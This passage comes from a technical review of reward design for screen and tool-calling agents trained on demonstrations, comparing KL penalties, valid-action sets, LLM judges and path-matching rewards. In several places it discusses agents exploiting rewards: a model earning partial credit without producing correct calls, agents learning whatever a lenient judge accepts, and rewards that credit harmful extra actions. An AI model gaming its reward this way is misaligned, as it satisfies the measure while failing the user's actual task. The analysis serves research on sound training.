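| Supervised stage | 44.5 | 64.6 | 13.0 |
| Both stages, β = 0 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| Both stages, β = 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| Both stages, β = 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| Both stages, β = 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

On phone steps where the instruction described the whole task, GRPO without the penalty raised the match rate at the first attempt but lowered it over four attempts, as expected if the agent had become less varied. The evidence is mixed, because both rates rose on the same steps when the instruction described only the single step, and on a set of logged web steps.

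On live tasks, the smallest penalty raised the number of successes from 25 to 29. This difference could easily be chance, although another pair of runs, without the new supervised method, showed the same gap (20 and 24). Larger penalties erased the gain. GRPO without any penalty produced most of the second stage's improvement, raising live success from 13.0% to 21.7%, so the matching reward was useful despite its false negatives.

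The course of training also supports using the penalty. The training reward rose about equally with and without it, but models trained without it later got worse at both logged steps and live tasks, and their choices became less varied. When the researchers trained models only to locate a described button or icon, performance stayed stable even without the penalty. Such tasks usually have one right answer, so this result is consistent with false negatives causing the instability. But the tasks also take only one step, so mistakes can't accumulate, which could also explain the stability.

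### How much a KL penalty can preserve

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes the limits of this reply clearer. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, reward minus penalty is highest at

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(R(a) / β)

Under the penalty, the ideal policy's probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the reference model chooses the Search button 51% of the time and Enter 49%. The table shows how often the ideal policy would choose the button, first with the mixed demonstrators and then with a single recording in which the demonstrator chose the button.

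| β | Rewards 0.51 and 0.49 | Rewards 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 61% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 88% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would change the exact figures, but the penalties that Yang and colleagues tried can preserve a mix of the demonstrators' choices only at the higher settings, and can't preserve an alternative that earns no reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on every action if the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But in the single-recording case at β = 0.05, the probability left for Enter is about two in a billion.

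*ARMOR* (2026) explains why the penalty is so mild. The penalty applies when the agent chooses actions that the reference model rarely chooses, but not when it abandons valid ones that the reference model often chose. In this example, the penalty for dropping Enter altogether is only 0.67β. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0007, less than a tenth of the reward gained by always pressing the button. The penalty probably helped in the experiments by slowing the change, since training stopped after 300 updates, well before it could reach the ideal policy.

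The reference model also limits what the penalty can protect. It has learned from the same recordings, so it may already have lost some alternatives. The formal argument by Yang and colleagues in fact depends on a reference that favors the demonstrator. If it gives the demonstrated action a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the KL divergence is at most ε, the total probability of valid alternatives is at most

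δ + √(ε/2)

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 20%. So the penalty makes matching scores a better guide to live success partly by keeping valid alternatives rare. A very confident reference policy can also make training unstable. In the experiments of *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), this happened when the reference policy's variance approached zero and the penalty and its gradients exploded.

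### Softening the penalty for a mismatch

Yang and colleagues also reduce negative advantages directly, because only the negative half of the reward is ambiguous. Their method, success-adaptive negative gradient scaling, multiplies each negative advantage in a group by

λ = min(λ₀ + κ p̂, 1)

where p̂ is the share of answers that match, λ₀ is a starting value and κ controls how λ changes with p̂. Positive advantages stay as they are. With a positive κ, the usual choice, λ rises as the agent matches more often. The reasoning is that once an agent mostly agrees with the demonstrator, its remaining mismatches are more likely to be real errors.

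For the 4-billion-parameter model, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. In the group with two matches, p̂ is 0.25 and λ is 0.875, so the advantage of each valid alternative changes from −0.58 to −0.51, and the advantage of each error changes by the same factor.

The method is better justified when demonstrators differ. With very large groups and λ fixed at 0, an agent trained on the 51/49 recordings would settle at 51/49. With λ fixed at 0.75 it would settle at 57/43, and at about 0.96 or higher it would end up always pressing the button. A low λ helps preserve the split because a rare match gets a larger positive advantage than a common one, while full penalties for mismatches cancel this benefit. The adaptive rule for the 4-billion-parameter model removes this protection, because it returns λ to 1 once a third of the answers match. With a single recording per state, even λ = 0 would eventually leave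 only the demonstrated action.

The chosen settings also soften very little. The next table shows the formula's results for groups of eight that contain at least one match and one mismatch.

| Parameters | λ₀ | κ | Number of matches at which λ is below 1 | Value of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 billion | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 or 2 | 0.69 or 0.88 |
| 7 billion | 1.4 | −0.5 | 7 | 0.96 |
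| 8 billion | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.75 |

For the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, the rule reduces penalties by only about 4%, and only in one kind of group. κ is negative for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the rule softens penalties when matches are common, which is the reverse of the original reasoning. The researchers say the method can help but is sensitive to its settings, and they left it out of experiments on other parts of their system.

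They tested it on the 4-billion-parameter model, where it has the most effect. Live success rose from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, again a difference of four tasks. On WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 web tasks, it rose from 22.2% to 24.4%, averaged over four runs. Two independent gains make a benefit plausible, but its size is uncertain.

A comparison with fixed scaling on the 3-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret. Live success was 19.1% with λ fixed at 0.75, 20.0% at 0.9, and 25.2% for the version the paper presents as adaptive. That version has exactly the same scores on every test as the model trained with the KL penalty alone. If it is the same model, fixed scaling did worse than no scaling, and the comparison doesn't test the adaptive rule.

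### Patching a run after a mismatch

When an agent works through a whole recording with its own answers in its history, a mismatch also ends the run, because the recording doesn't include the screen that the agent's action would have produced. The agent therefore never practices the later steps. *UI-S1* uses semi-online reinforcement learning, which replaces the mismatched action with the demonstrator's and continues from the next recorded screen. A threshold limits the number of replacements per run.

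Each step earns 0.1 for correct format, 0.4 for the right action type and 0.5 for an exact match. The return at a step also includes later rewards, each weighted half as much as the one before, up to and including the first mismatch. Training combines this return with a comparison of whole runs.

In the flight form, an agent might fill the first two fields in the demonstrator's order and then choose the field the demonstrator filled last. Its return at the first step is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 1.63. An agent that starts with the return date gets 0.5 for that step and no credit for later steps, even if they are correct. Counting later rewards therefore widens the gap between a match and a valid alternative. The patch then replaces the agent's choice in the history with entering the origin.

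Despite this, the method did much better than ordinary step-by-step matching. The table gives live success on AndroidWorld for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Live success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.7 |
| GRPO on separate logged states | 15.7 |
| Semi-online training | 30.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then semi-online training | 34.0 |

Patching accounts for only part of this gain. In the last setting, live success was 30.0% with no patches, 34.0% with one patch per run and 34.5% with no limit. These patches included no reasoning. When another model wrote reasoning for one patched step per run, success fell to 24.6%, perhaps because that model's style differed from the agent's. The semi-online method also changes the history, the use of later rewards and the comparison of whole runs, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

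The researchers also tried counting rewards to the end of the patched run, which gives an out-of-order step some credit for later matches. With one patch, success was 27.9%, compared with 28.0% when they stopped counting at the first mismatch. With two patches, it was 27.7%, compared with 28.9%. These differences are too small to favor either rule. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) builds on the semi-online approach and also bases each step's credit on the outcome.

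### Hard states and states with many valid actions

None of these replies distinguishes a low match rate caused by mistakes from one caused by correct alternatives to the demonstrated step. Suppose an agent matches the demonstration in two of eight answers at each of two logged states. In the empty flight form, the other six answers correctly fill different fields. On a crowded toolbar, the other six click the wrong icon. The match rate is 25% in both cases, so adaptive scaling with the 4-billion model's settings assigns −0.51 to every mismatch. The correct answers should have received no penalty, and the penalty for the wrong clicks should not have been reduced. A KL penalty doesn't depend on correctness, and patching replaces both right and wrong answers with the demonstrator's action.

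Training can also make the scaling rule look more justified than it is. As the agent adopts the demonstrator's habits, the match rate rises and λ returns to 1, even if the remaining mismatches are valid. If five answers match and the other three are valid alternatives, each alternative gets −1.29, more than twice its penalty in the original group.

The same ambiguity affects which steps are used for training. Before training, Yang and colleagues had another model answer each step ten times and discarded the step if fewer than three answers matched the recording. This removes many wrong labels, but it would often remove the empty flight form too, because a model without a preferred order matches the recording there only a quarter of the time. Their experiments therefore probably include few states with many valid actions, and false negatives could do more harm in unfiltered data.

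Developers need information beyond the match rate to separate the two cases. In mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a language model to review answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, then uses these reviews to estimate the checker's false-negative rate and correct the training signal. A single average rate would not be enough for demonstrations, because the rate varies between states. For an agent without a preferred order, it is 75% at the first field of the flight form and 0% on a screen with one valid button. The reviewer would therefore have to judge the mismatches at each state.

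## The case for crediting any equivalent action

Developers can keep using logged states and still credit an action that differs from the demonstrated one if they know which other actions were acceptable on that screen. They can have people list the acceptable actions in advance, or use a language model to check whether the agent's action is equivalent to the demonstrator's. Neither method requires executing the agent's action.

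### How LiteGUI collects valid actions

AgentNetBench, a collection of logged desktop tasks for testing agents, accepts several actions per step. LiteGUI, by Wu and colleagues, bases a training reward on similar sets of acceptable actions. Its recordings come from Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that reads screenshots, rather than from people. One copy of the model carried out tasks on an Ubuntu desktop while a second copy checked each proposed action three times. An action went ahead if at least two checks approved it. Otherwise the first copy revised its proposal, for up to three rounds. This produced 30,000 recordings, which the researchers cut into about 70,000 training samples of up to three steps each.

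The alternative actions came from the model, which answered the last step of a sample five times, with settings that made its answers more varied. After duplicates were removed, human annotators compared each remaining answer with the screen and the task, and kept those that moved the task forward. Checking about 11,000 samples this way took 120 hours, or some 39 seconds per sample.

Because annotators only review what the model proposes, the sets miss actions that the model rarely takes, and they are least complete where it most strongly favors one action. An alternative that the model chooses one time in ten has a 41% chance of appearing among five answers, and one chosen one time in fifty has a 10% chance. On the empty flight form, five answers from a model with no preferred order would cover about three of the four fields on average. If the model starts with the origin nine times in ten,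 they would cover about one and a half.

In one published example, the task is to create a folder in Ubuntu's file manager. The annotators accepted right-clicking an empty part of the window, clicking the three-dot icon in the top bar, and pressing Ctrl+Shift+N. Right-clicking only opens a menu, from which the agent still has to choose a command, while the shortcut issues the command directly. The agent therefore gets credit for different routes as well as for strictly equivalent actions, and a longer route gets as much credit as a shorter one.

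### Scoring an answer against the set

The reward compares the agent's action a with each accepted action a* using the formula

φ(a, a*) = (10 · type + 5 · position + 4 · value) / (sum of the weights that apply)

Type is 1 if the two actions are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Position is 1 in the central part of the target's box and falls to 0.5 at its edge. Outside the box it is 0.5 · exp(−d/200), where d is the distance to the edge. Value covers typed text and keys, and is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 otherwise. Position and value count only if the accepted action has them. The agent receives the highest score over the whole set:

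R(a) = max φ(a, a*), over all a* in the valid-action set

Suppose the recording for the folder task contains the shortcut, and the agent's 16 answers include four of each of the three accepted actions and four that incorrectly press Delete. The table shows the scores and the resulting GRPO advantages, assuming both kinds of click land in the center of their targets.

| Four answers each | Score, shortcut only | Advantage | Score, full set | Advantage |
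|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+Shift+N | 1 | +1.30 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Click on the three-dot icon | 0 | −0.97 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Right-click on empty space | 0 | −0.97 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Delete | 0.71 | +0.65 | 0.71 | −1.73 |

If the shortcut is the only accepted answer, partial credit for using the keyboard makes a wrong key score higher than two correct clicks. Accepting every correct action corrects the signs for all three actions.

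The partial credit is still very generous. A click of the right type earns at least 0.67 wherever it lands, and a wrong key earns 0.71. Adding actions to the set can also raise the score of mistakes. If the recording had contained the click on the icon, Delete would have scored 0, but including the shortcut in the set raises its score to 0.71. This does little harm when the group contains a correct answer, but otherwise training reinforces whichever mistakes most resemble an accepted action.

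### The ablation on a small model

Training starts with distillation, in which a small model learns from a teacher's probabilities, as in *MAGA*. The teacher, again Qwen3-VL-32B, receives a hint, which is the accepted action closest to the small model's answer. The second stage is GRPO. Its full reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the action score, 0.1 to format and length, and the remaining 0.3 to a planning reward. To set the planning reward, Qwen3-VL-32B rates the list of subtasks that the agent writes with each answer.

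Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on a 2-billion-parameter model. OSWorld and Lite-Bench measure success on live desktop tasks, while ScreenSpot-Pro only tests whether the model can locate items on a screen. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | OSWorld (%) | Lite-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.16 | 6.04 | 32.35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.56 | 3.25 | 37.96 |
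| Fine-tuning, then single-answer GRPO | 33.47 | 3.77 | 42.65 |
| Distillation without a hint | 41.87 | 9.32 | 51.47 |
| Distillation with the closest valid action as a hint | 42.50 | 11.56 | 55.88 |
| The same, then single-answer GRPO | 42.37 | 6.56 | 52.94 |
| The same, then single-answer GRPO with planning reward | 42.50 | 8.13 | 59.20 |
| The same, then multi-answer GRPO | 42.69 | 11.84 | 60.58 |
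| The same, then multi-answer GRPO with planning reward | 43.13 | 13.24 | 63.13 |

Single-answer GRPO cut the distilled model's success rate on OSWorld by 43%. The multi-answer reward instead raised it 0.28 points above distillation alone, or about one task in 361, so crediting several actions mainly prevented that loss. On Lite-Bench, it also improved on distillation alone by 4.7 points. Scores for locating items barely changed, as expected when there is usually only one right target.

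OSWorld success rose slightly, from 3.25% to 3.77%, when single-answer GRPO was applied after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues and of *UI-S1*, in which matching rewards improved models on live tasks. A model that has already learned to copy single recordings has fewer alternative actions to lose. The distilled model may have had more because it learned from a teacher's probabilities.

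Some of the gap between the two rewards could have other causes. The single-answer run had no KL penalty, and adding one might have limited the damage. The multi-answer reward also had cleaner labels if the single-answer run used the recorded actions rather than answers that annotators had checked. The five runs appear to be repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

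The Lite-Bench figures need particular care. The benchmark has 160 tasks, and 63.13% is 101 of them. But five runs of 160 tasks can't produce the 52.94% reported for single-answer GRPO, which equals 36 out of 68, so some rows may come from a smaller set of tasks than the final one. Some test tasks also follow the same workflows as training examples, with only the names or values changed.

With the full method, a larger LiteGUI model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, rose from 16.7% to 22.7% on OSWorld. No ablation tests the multi-answer reward separately at that size, so the evidence for it comes from one group's experiment with one small model.

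### How much variety the agent kept

The researchers also sampled eight answers at each of 50 logged states that had several accepted actions.

| Model | Share of answers that were valid | Different valid actions per state | Share of the set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation without a hint | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Distillation with the closest valid action | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Final model | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

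They conclude that GRPO with the full reward made the agent more accurate without causing its choices to collapse. The figures support this, but the agent's choices varied little to begin with. The final model averaged 0.66 different valid actions per state, or 33 across the 50 states. It gave eight answers per state, so its 255 valid answers must have come from at least 32 states. It therefore gave the same valid action each time it was right, except possibly at one state, where it could have used two.

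This makes the drop on OSWorld harder to explain. If all 16 answers in a group are the same valid alternative, their action scores are equal and provide no training signal for GRPO. False negatives do harm only when the group also contains a match or a mistake with partial credit, like the Delete key in the folder example. By the same arithmetic, the distilled model used more than one valid action at no more than four of the 50 states before GRPO began, though it may have varied more during training. Measuring the single-answer model at the same states would help to settle the question, but it is not one of the three models in the table.

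### Asking a language model instead

A judge model can credit alternatives that no annotator listed. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), the judge is prompted to compare descriptions of the human's action and the agent's and decide whether both express the same intent. *HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider rule, under which an agent's step matches a recorded one if it performs an equivalent action or achieves the same subgoal. Several of the agent's steps can also together match one recorded step. Under this rule, an agent that types the address of a flight-search form could match a demonstrator who reached the form through the menus.

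HATS uses this rule to produce training data, not to reward individual steps. The system first explores an app, and a model writes an instruction for a meaningful part of what happened. An agent then tries to follow the instruction, and the judge calculates

R = recorded steps that the agent matched / all recorded steps

If R is below 0.7, a model adds missing details to the instruction and the agent tries again. Only runs that pass become training data. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 of these runs completed 22.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 11.3% for OS-Genesis, an earlier method that writes each instruction only once. HATS also changes how the system explores, so this result doesn't measure how often the judge is right.

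In a smaller test on 20 tasks, Shao and colleagues replaced R with the share of the agent's steps that matched a recorded one, and success fell from 50.8% to 36.0%. They explain that R detects missing steps, which are the main problem when an instruction is vague. As a training reward, R would fail to penalize harmful extra steps, since an agent that matches every recorded step and then deletes an unrelated file still scores 1.

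### How reliable the judges are

There is little evidence on how well judges assess single actions, and most of it concerns related questions. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with a judge's checks of postconditions (the results that a step should produce) in 41 of 50 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026), different judge models matched generated actions to reference actions and made the same decision on 90.4% of reference steps. The choice of judge therefore matters little there, but the judges could all be making the same mistakes.

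Some judges are too lenient. *iOSWorld* (2026) used one judge that was given the whole run and another that assessed each screenshot separately. The per-screenshot judge agreed less well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.61 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). It was mainly too lenient, because a requirement counted as met if any one screenshot showed evidence of it. The whole-run judge was more balanced. In its 148 disagreements with people on individual requirements, it was too lenient in 79 and too strict in 69.

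The planning judge in LiteGUI agreed with people 90.0% of the time. It approved 94.5% of the examples that people rated highly, but people had rated only 81.2% of its approved examples highly. These figures imply that it approved about 13% of the examples people had rejected. If a judge of single actions were as accurate, it could separate the two cases that a match rate can't distinguish. On average, it would accept 5.7 of six answers that correctly fill a different field in the flight form and 0.8 of six clicks on the wrong toolbar icon.

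A test of the LiteGUI teacher suggests that it often fails to recognize alternative correct actions. At 50 logged states, the teacher scored two actions that people had accepted and one taken from an unrelated screen. Without a hint, it scored the accepted action higher than the unrelated one in only 46% of comparisons. Giving it one of the accepted actions as a hint raised this to 77%. The hinted action had an average score of 0.98, so nearly all the remaining failures involved the other accepted action, which scored higher than the unrelated one at only 27 or 28 of the 50 states. These scores measure the teacher's support for an action during distillation, and asking it directly whether two actions are equivalent might work better.

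Errors also matter more in training than in testing, because an agent can learn to produce whatever a lenient judge accepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement figures don't rule this out.

A judge also takes more computation than a set, because annotators check a set once but a judge has to assess new answers throughout training. With 16 answers to each of 70,000 samples, a single pass would require about 1.1 million judgments. Wu and colleagues used two servers for the planning judge when training the small model and four for the larger one. Developers could reduce the number of calls by consulting the judge only about mismatches and storing its verdict for each distinct action at a logged state. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), the judge instead assesses a whole run in one request, deciding for every step which subgoal it serves and whether it makes progress. That saves calls,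 but the judge can use the screens that followed each step, and no such screen exists for an agent's alternative action at a logged state.

### Similar commands, different effects

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a file to the trash in Ubuntu's file manager. With the file already selected, the demonstrator presses Delete. The agent presses Shift+Delete, which erases the file permanently. Both actions are key presses, and a judge given only the description "delete the selected file" for each would probably rate their intent as the same. If the LiteGUI formula counts the shared key as a partial match, the agent's action scores 12/14, or 0.86.

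Annotators would reject Shift+Delete, but leaving it out of the valid-action set doesn't prevent this score, because the formula still compares it with Delete. Developers could avoid this by requiring keys to match exactly, or by keeping rejected actions and scoring them 0. Shao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with buttons. A plus sign may create a folder on one screen and add a contact on another, and "OK", "Confirm" and "Done" can have different effects.

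Suppose the task is to open `budget.ods`, which is already selected. The demonstrator double-clicks the file, and the agent presses Enter. Enter scores 0 because it is a different type of action and has no position to compare, even though both actions open the file and lead to the same screen. A valid-action set would credit Enter if the model had proposed it and an annotator had accepted it.

If `budget_old.ods` is selected instead, the double-click still opens the right file, but Enter opens the wrong one. A judge therefore has to see which file is selected, and a rule that Enter always equals a double-click would sometimes be wrong. The instruction can matter too. Lite-Bench counts a file task as failed if the agent uses the terminal, even though a typed command can create the same folder as the file manager.

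### Loose matching as a guide to exploration

A loose match is less risky when it doesn't determine the reward. In 2018, Liu and colleagues introduced workflow-guided exploration, which uses demonstrations to limit what an agent tries. They turned each demonstrated step into many broader descriptions, such as "click any image" or "type a value from the instruction into a box near the word *From*". An exploring policy chose one description per step, then picked at random among the actions that fitted it. Its reward depended on the result of the task, so it gradually learned which descriptions led to success. Its successful runs then trained a second, more capable policy, which never copied the demonstrations directly.

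In the four-field flight form, one such description might allow the agent to type any of the four values into any of the four fields. Only four of these 16 possible actions are valid at the start. Rewarding every action that fits the description would therefore credit 12 mistakes, including entering Seattle as the origin. These mistakes would only waste time if the description were used to limit exploration instead, because a form with the wrong origin earns less at the end.

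The table compares success rates on four small web tasks. The alternative method first imitated the demonstrations and then trained on task results.

| Task | Imitation, then task results (%) | Exploring policy alone (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 5 | 78 | 100 |
| Fill in a form whose layout changes | 99 | 9 | 100 |
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 0 | 43 | 84 |
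| Act on every matching social media post | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the original flight-search page, the full method earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 from a single demonstration, compared with 0.57 for an earlier system that used about 80. On several of the hardest tasks, the full method also performed better with ten demonstrations than imitation did with 1,000.

Agents first trained by imitation often pressed Submit before ticking all the boxes. Liu and colleagues suggest that they did so because every demonstration included Submit, while the boxes varied. A reward for matching demonstrations creates a similar preference for the most common demonstrated action, although these agents learned theirs through imitation.

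The experiment doesn't compare loose and exact matching as rewards, and its agents were small networks rather than language models. Like other methods that train on task results, this one needs a live environment and occasional success. In the task with social media posts, the exploring policy had a 0% success rate, so the second policy had almost nothing to learn from.

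## The case for crediting any valid order or route

Crediting several actions at one logged state solves only part of the problem, because an agent that starts differently may also need to continue differently. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a meeting with Ben on Tuesday, at an hour when he is free and in a room that is available. The demonstrator makes three tool calls:

`get_calendar(person=Ben)`

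`list_rooms(day=Tuesday)`

`book_meeting(time=15:00, room=4)`

The two look-ups are independent, but the booking needs both results. An agent that lists the rooms first has made a valid start, and a valid-action set with both look-ups would give it credit. It should then read Ben's calendar, but the second action in the demonstration is to list the rooms. A reward that compares actions by position marks the calendar call as wrong, and would give credit for listing the rooms again.

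Training on separate logged states avoids this mismatch only because those states follow the demonstrator's order, so the agent never practices finishing a task that it starts in a different order.

To credit that order, the reward has to compare the agent's whole path with the demonstration, and the agent needs a way to continue along its path. Continuing is easy for the two look-ups, because the recording contains both results and a program can return them in either order. It is harder for screens and for calls that change something, where the agent needs a working copy of the software. For example, a recording of the flight form filled in from top to bottom doesn't include the form with only the return date entered.

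### Four rules for comparing paths

Developers can compare a path with a demonstration in at least four ways. *Exact order* requires the same calls in the same order and no others. *Reference order* requires all the demonstrated calls in the demonstrated order. *Any order* requires all the demonstrated calls, in any order. *Dependency order* requires all the demonstrated calls, with each one after the calls whose results it needs. In this comparison, the last three rules ignore extra calls, and every rule requires identical arguments.

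| Agent's calls | Correct? | Exact order | Reference order | Any order | Dependency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, rooms, book | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Rooms, calendar, book | yes | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Calendar, rooms, Ben's contact details, book | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Calendar, book, rooms | no | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
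| Calendar, rooms, book, cancel another of Ben's meetings | no | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ask a scheduling tool for a free time and room, book | yes | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

In the fourth row, the agent books room 4 before finding out which rooms are free. The guess happens to be right, so the any-order rule gives full credit, and training would encourage guessing. Dependency order is the only rule that scores the first four rows correctly. It still gives credit in the row with the cancelled meeting, because it ignores extra calls. Developers could reduce this risk by ignoring only extra calls to tools that can't change anything.

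### Exact, graded and gated rewards

Several rewards for tool calls are stricter about the order of calls than the table suggests, because they apply to one turn at a time. A turn can contain several calls, but developers split longer recordings into separate prompts.

The strictest of them, in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), is 1 if the answer has the right format and the tool's name and all the arguments match, and 0 otherwise. It compares arguments by name, so `book_meeting(room=4, time=15:00)` matches the demonstrated booking.

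Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit. Their program tries different pairings of the agent's calls with the reference calls and keeps the one with the highest total of three scores:

- for tool names, the number that appear in both sets of calls, divided by the number that appear in either;
- for argument names, the same ratio, calculated for each reference call and added up;
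- for argument values, one point for each value that matches.

The reward is

R = 6 × (total score / highest possible score) − 3

so it runs from −3 to 3. A separate point rewards the right format.

A call to the wrong tool can earn much of this credit if its arguments happen to match. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a gated reward, which gives such a call nothing. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if it also has the right argument names, and the last 0.3 only if all the values match as well. The next table applies the three rewards to the earlier example in which a customer asks to cancel order 1042, leaving out the points for format.

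| Agent's call | Exact (Tool-N1) | Graded (ToolRL) | Gated (MATCH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_order(id=1042)` | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| `delete_order(id=1043)` | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| `get_order(id=1042)` | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gating removes the look-up's credit but leaves most of the credit for deleting the wrong order. If a GRPO group contains one of each call, the gated reward gives the wrong deletion an advantage of +0.32 and the look-up −1.35. The other two rewards give both calls −0.71. The strict rule is safer for calls that can do damage.

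The agent's freedom to reorder calls depends on how the demonstrator grouped them into turns. If the demonstrator made both look-ups for Ben's meeting in one turn, an agent that makes them in reverse order within one turn gets full credit from the graded and gated rewards. An agent that only lists the rooms, planning to read the calendar next, gets 0 on the graded scale and 0.5 on the gated one. If the demonstrator read the calendar in a turn of its own, an agent that starts by listing only the rooms gets −3 on the graded scale and 0 on the gated one, the lowest score for a tool call under each reward.

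The gated reward can also depend on the order of calls within a turn, because it goes through the reference calls one by one and pairs each with the best match still available. Suppose the reference reads Ana's and Ben's calendars, but the agent reads Ben's and then Cleo's. Both of the agent's calls match the reference call for Ana's calendar equally well. If the program breaks ties by taking the first, it uses up the agent's call for Ben's calendar, and the calls score 0.70. If the agent had listed Cleo's first, the same calls would have scored 0.85. Searching for the best overall pairing, as Qian and colleagues do, avoids this.

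### Evidence on partial credit

Qian and colleagues compared their graded reward with one that gives credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls in a turn is right. They trained three small models on 4,000 examples and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling.

| Starting model | Graded, overall (%) | Whole set, overall (%) | Graded, multi-turn (%) | Whole set, multi-turn (%) |
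|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.20 | 36.72 | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 52.98 | 51.40 | 3.75 | 5.62 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.10 | 35.95 | 1.37 | 1.12 |

Every model scored higher overall with the graded reward, but not on the multi-turn tasks, where planning a sequence of calls matters most. For the smallest model, the largest difference was in recognizing requests that none of the tools could serve (56% against 12%). On one set of ordinary single-turn calls, that model scored about the same with either reward. The Llama model improved mainly at making calls. Both rewards treat the calls in a turn as an unordered set, so the experiment tests the effect of partial credit but doesn't show whether accepting any valid order helps.

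Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that partial credit lowered accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.82% on single-turn BFCL tasks when it was rewarded only for fully correct calls. Adding a reward of 0.2 for the right format, even when the call was wrong, lowered the score to 83.74%, and adding another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. They suggest that the model learned to earn the partial credit without getting the whole call right.

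The two results are compatible because the experiments gave partial credit for different things. Zhang and colleagues tested points that don't depend on the arguments, while the graded reward rises as each argument improves. Their model was also larger and was trained on about 70,000 examples. A stronger model produces exact matches more often, so it relies less on partial credit to learn.

*ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the rewards more directly. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, training with the exact reward gave 53.91% on BFCL and training with the graded one gave 56.96%, averaged over five test runs. Liu, Yin and colleagues added the gated reward and tested all three with both the full training set and a curriculum that selects examples of suitable difficulty as the model improves. API-Bank, the other test, covers tool use in conversations.

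| Reward | API-Bank, all data (%) | API-Bank, curriculum (%) | BFCL, all data (%) | BFCL, curriculum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
| Graded | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| Gated | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

The ranking is the same in every column. However, the exact reward's BFCL results without the curriculum are identical in every category to those of Feng and colleagues, so the two sets of results should count as one experiment.

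The gated reward's advantage probably isn't due to a lucky choice of settings. With six other ways of dividing the credit among tool, argument names and values, its curriculum version scored between 69.3% and 72.5% on API-Bank, compared with 65.3% for the graded reward. But the two rewards differ in more than gating. The gated reward gives credit for argument names only if they all match, and does the same for values, so it is stricter within a call.

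### Rewarding a whole run in dependency order

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) let the agent carry out the whole task before comparing its work with the reference. They built 20 simulated services, including banking, email and shopping, with 343 tools in total. The services keep track of changes, so an agent that transfers money sees the new balance.

Their coverage score applies the dependency-order rule:

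coverage = (1/N) Σ m(g) · o(g), summed over the N reference calls g

m(g) is 1 if the agent made a call to the same tool with all the same argument names, and o(g) is 1 if the calls that g depends on came earlier. If the agent books a room before listing the rooms, it gets credit for both look-ups but not for the booking, so its coverage is 2/3.

Coverage alone would encourage an agent to make as many calls as possible, since an extra call might match something. The reward therefore includes a penalty when the number of calls n exceeds a budget B:

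efficiency = −0.5 × max(0, n − B) / B

B is one and a half times the number of reference calls, rounded up. A task with three reference calls has a budget of five, so the agent can make two extra calls without a penalty. The total reward is

R = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.2 × names + 0.1 × values

Validity measures whether the calls are well formed and run without error. The names term is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference, and the values term is the average share of matching argument values. For Ben's meeting, if every call runs without error, the formula gives these totals:

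| Agent's run | Reward |
|---|---|
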